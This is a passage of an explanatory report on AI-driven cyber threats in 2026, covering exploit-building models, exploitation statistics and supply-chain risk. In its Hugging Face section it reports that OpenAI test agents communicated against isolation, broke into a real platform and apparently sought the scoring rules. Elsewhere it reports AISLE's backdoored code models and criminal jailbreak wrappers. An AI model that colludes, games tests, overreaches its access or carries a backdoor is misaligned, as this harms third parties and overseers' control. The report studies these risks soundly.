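An attacker can't use a flaw until somebody builds an exploit for it. Noticing the missing length check is enough to find the FreeBSD flaw, but an exploit has to make the machine obey commands instead of crashing, and has only about 300 bytes to do it in. Mythos needed more than 1,000 bytes and spread them over 15 network requests. When Fort described the same constraint to the small models, none proposed this. Several suggested other approaches that looked plausible, but AISLE didn't build or run them, and Fort wrote that his tests don't show open models finding and weaponising the flaw by themselves.

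AISLE's results show that it can find software flaws and often fix them. The code it sends maintainers to prove that a flaw is real may do no more than crash a program, which is far less than taking control of a computer.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence, treats finding flaws and exploiting them separately. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that on one benchmark of 41 browser flaws, Mythos Preview reached the highest level of control on 16 to 18, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on one or two. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute,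 also reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws, because it had no benchmark hard enough to separate the best models. It looked instead at 21 organisations, whose serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, so they were searching much harder than before. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos's first scan of curl, which other AI tools had already searched, found one low-severity vulnerability. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it produced fewer false positives and judged severity better. This is partly because a model that can build an exploit can prove a flaw is real.

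Mythos isn't the only model that can help build exploits. In *FreeBSoD*, a researcher at the security firm Praetorian describes spending a few days hunting for bugs in FreeBSD with Claude Opus 4.6, then producing two working exploits over a weekend. But the researcher was a professional using one of the strongest public models of the time, so the case provides little evidence of what an amateur could do with a small open model.

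### Would restricting the best models slow attackers?

Baloo thinks restricting access to cyber-capable AI models hurts defenders more than attackers. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she acknowledges the case for restrictions. A capable model makes years of expertise available to many more people, and limiting access can delay attackers even if it doesn't stop the most determined. But defenders need the same abilities to find and repair flaws, and she says they are always short of time, people and tools. She compares the restrictions to the 1990s export controls on cryptography, which in her view mainly delayed defenders. She advises CISOs to assume that their adversaries have capable models too.

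AISLE has a commercial interest in this argument, because it can win customers from the frontier labs more easily if the model matters less. It was also a European company that depended partly on American models. In June 2026, Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* described how a US government directive had suspended access to Mythos for people who weren't US nationals.

The evidence supports Baloo most strongly on finding flaws. If a cheap model can search a whole kernel for less than $100, withholding Mythos will not stop attackers from searching too. Attackers can also tolerate a worse scanner than AISLE's, because they have no maintainers to annoy with false alarms and may need only one good flaw. Uren (2026) went further in June, arguing in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had closed the gap with the frontier.

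A restriction can still delay attackers who can't build exploits themselves, including those who only need help exploiting a vulnerability that a public advisory has already described. Mythos's seven-month lead gives a rough idea of how long that delay might last, if other developers catch up at the usual pace and release what they build. Baloo said in 1Password's *Why risk acceptance isn't a viable option with Jaya Baloo* that attackers would have a strong advantage if they could both find new vulnerabilities and exploit them, potentially at scale and autonomously.

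Baloo calls open-weight models "unquestionably both" an insurance policy for defenders and a gift to attackers. Defenders who run their own model don't depend on a foreign supplier, but they have to trust whoever made or altered it. On Open Source Security, she described AISLE's research on backdoored models, which appear to repair code while inserting malicious code into particular projects. AISLE tried this on models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM to show how easily an attacker could do the same.

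## How much the threat has changed by late 2026

By mid-2026 Baloo was warning, in an interview with 1Password, of the advantage attackers would gain if they could use AI to find and exploit new flaws autonomously. But she also complained that the industry had raised the subject to a level of hype "not that beneficial to actually doing something about the problem". According to the podcast's summary, she wants security teams to start with the problems they already know about. Many organisations have poor records of their machines and software, long backlogs of fixes and incomplete logs, all problems that predate language models.

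The two points are compatible, because each of these weaknesses helps a faster attacker. A company can't patch a server it doesn't know it has, and if its backlog is long, an urgent fix may wait behind hundreds of others. Without good logs, it can't tell whether someone got in before it installed the patch.

Rapid7's figures for 2025 support her emphasis on old problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that in 44% of the incidents Rapid7 investigated, the attacker got in with a valid account that had no second login factor. The intruder who entered Avast in 2019 got in the same way. Software vulnerabilities accounted for 25%. These are only the cases that reached one company, but they suggest that many attackers didn't need a new flaw.

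### Should organisations ever accept a known flaw?

Risk acceptance is a formal decision to leave a known problem alone because fixing it would cost more than the harm it is likely to cause. Baloo calls it "a nonsense term". She has watched organisations get used to small unresolved problems until these added up to a serious failure. In the KPN break-in, for example, many of the machines the teenager took over might have looked unimportant on their own.

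The usual reply is that no organisation has the staff to fix everything. Czarniak (2026), writing for Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, makes this argument in *Demystifying AI Exploits*. Security teams already have more findings than they can handle, and AI tools produce them faster than engineers can review them. Czarniak recommends strict patching deadlines and a written risk acceptance for every exception, so that managers can see what remains unfixed.

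Czarniak also suggests ranking flaws with a score from 0 to 100. In the sample version, technical severity counts for 20%, the exposure and sensitivity of the machine for 40%, and the evidence that attackers are interested for 40%. A flaw with a severity of 98 scores only about 40 if it is on an internal machine that holds nothing sensitive and an attack is only theoretical, because the machine and the threat each score 25. A flaw with a severity of 65 scores 93 if it is on a public server full of customer data and relevant attackers are already exploiting it. The team should fix the second flaw first, despite its lower severity.

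In practice, Baloo is closer to this position than her slogan suggests. AISLE's goal is zero *exploitable* vulnerabilities, which allows flaws that no attacker can use to remain. She also ranked work by priority in October 2026, when she advised organisations to start replacing old encryption in the systems closest to the edge of the network. She and Czarniak differ mainly over whether anyone should formally accept that the lowest-ranked flaws will never be fixed.

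That depends partly on how much work repairs take, which AI may reduce. For *The AI security question leaders should be asking instead*, Zorz (2026) interviewed a security leader at the software company Gremlin, which had handled nine times as many vulnerabilities without hiring anyone. This is only one company's experience, and Baloo has an interest in the idea that a backlog can reach zero because AISLE sells this kind of help. Even after a fix is written, someone may have to test it and restart a system that customers are using. Some old equipment will never receive a patch, so its owner has to replace it, isolate it or live with the risk.

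### How quickly do attackers use new flaws?

The best-known figures on speed come from Rapid7's *The Attack Cycle is Accelerating* (2026). Rapid7 measured how long newly published flaws took to enter the catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, which is kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. Between 2024 and 2025 the median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. The mean is much higher because a few flaws enter the catalogue only after many months.

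This interval only approximates the time to exploit, because CISA lists a flaw after it has evidence of an attack. The interval would also shrink if CISA worked faster. The measure also hides zero-days. If attackers use a flaw for a month before anyone publishes it, and CISA lists it on the day of publication, the interval is zero. The comparison between years may also be biased. Flaws published late in 2025 had little time to show long intervals, so if Rapid7 followed the 2024 flaws for longer, part of the fall in the mean comes from that difference in follow-up.

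Mandiant measures from the patch to the first known exploitation, and its mean for recent cases is minus 7 days. Czarniak takes this to mean that attackers often exploit vulnerabilities a week before a patch exists. The mean by itself doesn't show that. Suppose attackers exploit five flaws at these times:

| Invented case | Days from patch to first exploitation |
|---|---|
| A | -60 |
| B | -10 |
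| C | 5 |
| D | 10 |
| E | 20 |

The total is -35 days, so the mean is -7 days, while the median is +5. Attackers exploited three of the five flaws only after the patch came out. Without case A, the mean would be about +6. The same set of attacks can therefore have a negative mean and a positive median. Mandiant and Rapid7 also measured different intervals.

A very negative time to exploit can also mean that the software maker was slow to issue a patch. If attackers start using a flaw on 1 March and the maker issues a patch on 8 March, the time to exploit is -7 days. If the patch takes until 30 April, it is -60 days, even though the attackers were no faster.

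For a company deciding how quickly to patch, the individual cases matter more than the mean. Baloo's rule at KPN was to patch serious flaws preferably within 24 hours. That would have protected a company in cases C, D and E. Patching, however fast, would not have helped in A and B, where the company would have needed good logs to notice the intruder and barriers between its systems to contain them.

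The evidence that exploitation accelerated further in 2026 is weaker. Cyber Daily's *Rapid7 warns AI-driven attacks are accelerating vulnerability exploitation* (2026) covers Rapid7's report on the first quarter, which gives the same fall in the median, from 8.5 days to 5, so these are probably the 2025 figures again.

### How many flaws do attackers use?

The security company VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

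With the share steady at 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws has doubled along with the number recorded, in round numbers from 700 of 50,000 to 1,400 of 100,000. If AI had only helped defenders find obscure flaws that no attacker wanted, the number exploited would have stayed at about 700 and the share would have halved. The share for 2026 may still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded in the autumn.

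The number of exploited flaws can double without the number of victims doubling. One flaw in a product that every company uses can do more damage than a hundred in obscure products, and attackers may be spreading a similar number of break-ins over more flaws. Defenders still have more work, because someone has to check whether each newly listed flaw affects the company, including the 98.6% that attackers never exploit. The best argument for Czarniak's ranking is that attackers use only 1.4% of flaws, so a team that fixed 100 at random would, on average, fix only one or two that attackers use.

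Exploitation was already growing before 2026. Rapid7 counted 71 newly disclosed serious vulnerabilities with confirmed exploitation in 2024 and 146 in 2025.

### How much of this is due to AI?

VulnCheck credits AI with most of the surge in recorded vulnerabilities. This is plausible, given how many flaws AISLE and Anthropic's tools reported in a few well-audited projects. But the surge reflects flaws being found, and defenders did much of that work. It is harder to say how much AI has sped up or multiplied attacks.

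In a statement of 22 May 2026 that Cyber Daily quoted, Rapid7's chief scientist, Raj Samani, said AI was "quietly rewriting" the idea that people are the weakest link. He cited the incidents Rapid7 handled in the first quarter of 2026, in which attackers got in through vulnerabilities 38% of the time and through social engineering, the manipulation of people, 24% of the time. These figures don't show whether the attackers used AI, and one quarter is a short period.

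In June, Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) described a more modest change. Criminals mainly use AI to speed up routine work, such as writing phishing messages, profiling targets, debugging code, forging documents and sorting stolen data. They haven't taken up fully autonomous hacking as Rapid7 had expected. Many of the products on sale are ordinary commercial models behind a new interface, with instructions meant to bypass their safeguards, and some are scams. Criminals also trade in stolen accounts for legitimate AI services.

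Daniel Kapellmann Zafra, a threat-intelligence engineer at Google, made a similar point at a conference in The Hague. He argued that AI speeds up existing attack techniques more than it creates "supermalware", as van der Beek reported in *5 vragen over de opkomst van ai en cyberaanvallen* (2026). Microsoft's annual defence report sounds more alarmed but also describes a change in speed, with AI "dramatically" accelerating threats, according to Monterie's *Ai jaagt cyberdreigingen aan, organisaties moeten veerkrachtig worden* (2026).

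Using AI for most of the routine tasks on Rapid7's list wouldn't shorten the time between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack, because tasks such as translating a ransom note or sorting stolen files come later. Help with code could shorten it, by letting attackers turn a public advisory into a working exploit sooner. But the drop Rapid7 measured happened in 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos, so models of that class can't have caused it.

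Changes in the criminal market may explain some of it. Rapid7 describes brokers who break into networks and sell the access to ransomware groups, and it counted 140 active groups in 2025, up from 102. With more buyers, brokers have more reason to attack a new flaw in its first few days, whether or not they use AI. To separate the effect of AI from that of the market, investigators would need evidence of AI use from many attacks, such as prompts or scripts left on seized machines, and would then have to compare those attacks with ones where AI played no part.

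AI has therefore probably contributed to faster exploitation, but nobody has measured by how much. Rapid7's study also relies on what criminals advertise and discuss, so it may miss state hackers, who have no reason to advertise. Baloo was right to make her warning about autonomous attacks conditional. AI systems could meet the condition by the summer of 2026, but Rapid7 had not found ordinary criminals relying on them.

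### Tampered models and dependence on a few suppliers

In September 2026 Baloo told Open Source Security that she worried more about how a company can know it can trust any model than about the cost of AI or the choice between American and Chinese suppliers. AISLE's research on backdoored models is about deliberate sabotage, in which someone alters a model before the customer receives it.

Planting a backdoor in an AI model resembles the 2017 attack on CCleaner's updates, but it is harder to detect. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that engineers can't read the way they read source code, and ordinary tests will miss a backdoor unless they happen to recreate the circumstances that trigger it. A digital signature can prove that a model hasn't changed since its maker released it, but not that the maker was honest or that nobody interfered earlier.

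Baloo recommends defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that one failure isn't fatal. For example, a company could treat a model's code like the work of an unknown contractor, reviewing it independently before use and giving it access only to what the task requires. She admits that people struggle to observe how a model reasons or to keep up with the number of actions it takes.

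AISLE's experiments show that tampering is possible, but Baloo didn't cite a case of criminals doing it. Attackers have targeted the software around models. AISLE's *Newsroom* reports that on 21 October 2026 someone published a version of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models, with a credential stealer inside. AISLE says its product caught the package within three minutes.

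Baloo also worries about depending on a few AI companies. When Mythos suddenly became unavailable to foreigners in June, she said, people realised how much they relied on technology that someone else could withdraw. She calls this an availability problem and a concentration risk, terms that security chiefs already use for cloud providers. She had already discussed how political instability was fracturing the technology supply chain in February, according to Beyond the Firewall's *From CISO to Founder* (2026).

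The remedies for these two problems conflict. A company that can switch between five models is less exposed if one supplier cuts it off, but it has to trust five models instead of one.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It was the year's clearest case of AI carrying out an attack by itself, and no criminals were involved. The evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

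Baloo sees two failures here, one of them in ordinary containment. She said the guardrails may have been lowered and the environment may have been too permissive. She also said OpenAI could have divided the environment further or used a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction. Both are old techniques for stopping an intruder from moving through a network.

She thinks the deeper failure was a gap between what the people running the test intended and how the agents interpreted the task. She called this gap "very real and very alarming" and said nobody understands well enough how to control it. Unlike a backdoor, it can arise without an attacker interfering with the model.

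METR's finding fits her reading, but it also fits a less innocent one. An agent might look for the scoring rules because it was unsure what its operators wanted, or because it knew and wanted a high score anyway. Clearer instructions might help in the first case but would do little in the second. Containment helps in both, so it is safer to rely on while the cause is uncertain. Czarniak similarly advises companies to run AI agents in isolated environments, give them short-lived credentials for a single task, and make a named person responsible for each agent.

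The break-in is also relevant to Baloo's warning about attackers, because it showed that hundreds of agents can work together on a real intrusion without a person directing each step. OpenAI had far more computing power and stronger models than most criminals have, so we can't infer from it how soon criminals could do the same. But it suggests that criminals have been slow to adopt autonomous hacking more because of access, cost and habit than because of limits in the technology.

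### Cryptography at the end of 2026

Baloo's oldest warning became topical again in the last weeks of the year. At ISC2's Security Congress in October, she questioned the assumption that organisations have until 2029 or 2030 to replace encryption that a quantum computer could break, such as RSA, a widely used form of public-key cryptography. *Partners urged to prepare customers for quantum "Q-Day" threat* (Page, 2026) reports that she asked what would happen if new mathematics provided "a different way to attack RSA" before such a computer existed. The article doesn't report her naming AI as the source of that mathematics.

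About five weeks later, AI did find new weaknesses. On 3 December, Lynn reported in *What's With The Sudden Sense Of Urgency About 'Q-Day'?* (2026) that technology companies were urging a faster switch after AI developers had told the American government about findings on current cryptography. Two days later, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) confirmed that each company's unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, but said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

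Baloo was therefore right that mathematics could move the deadline without a quantum computer, but her example of RSA has held up less well so far. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings don't break the version of RSA common in online finance. A search found no statement by Baloo about the December announcement.

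Her October advice applies whichever algorithm fails first. She told organisations to list where they use cryptography, work out which uses matter most to the business, and test whether the replacements break anything, with milestones at three, six and twelve months. Companies in the same sector often share suppliers, so she suggested that they jointly press those suppliers to update their products.
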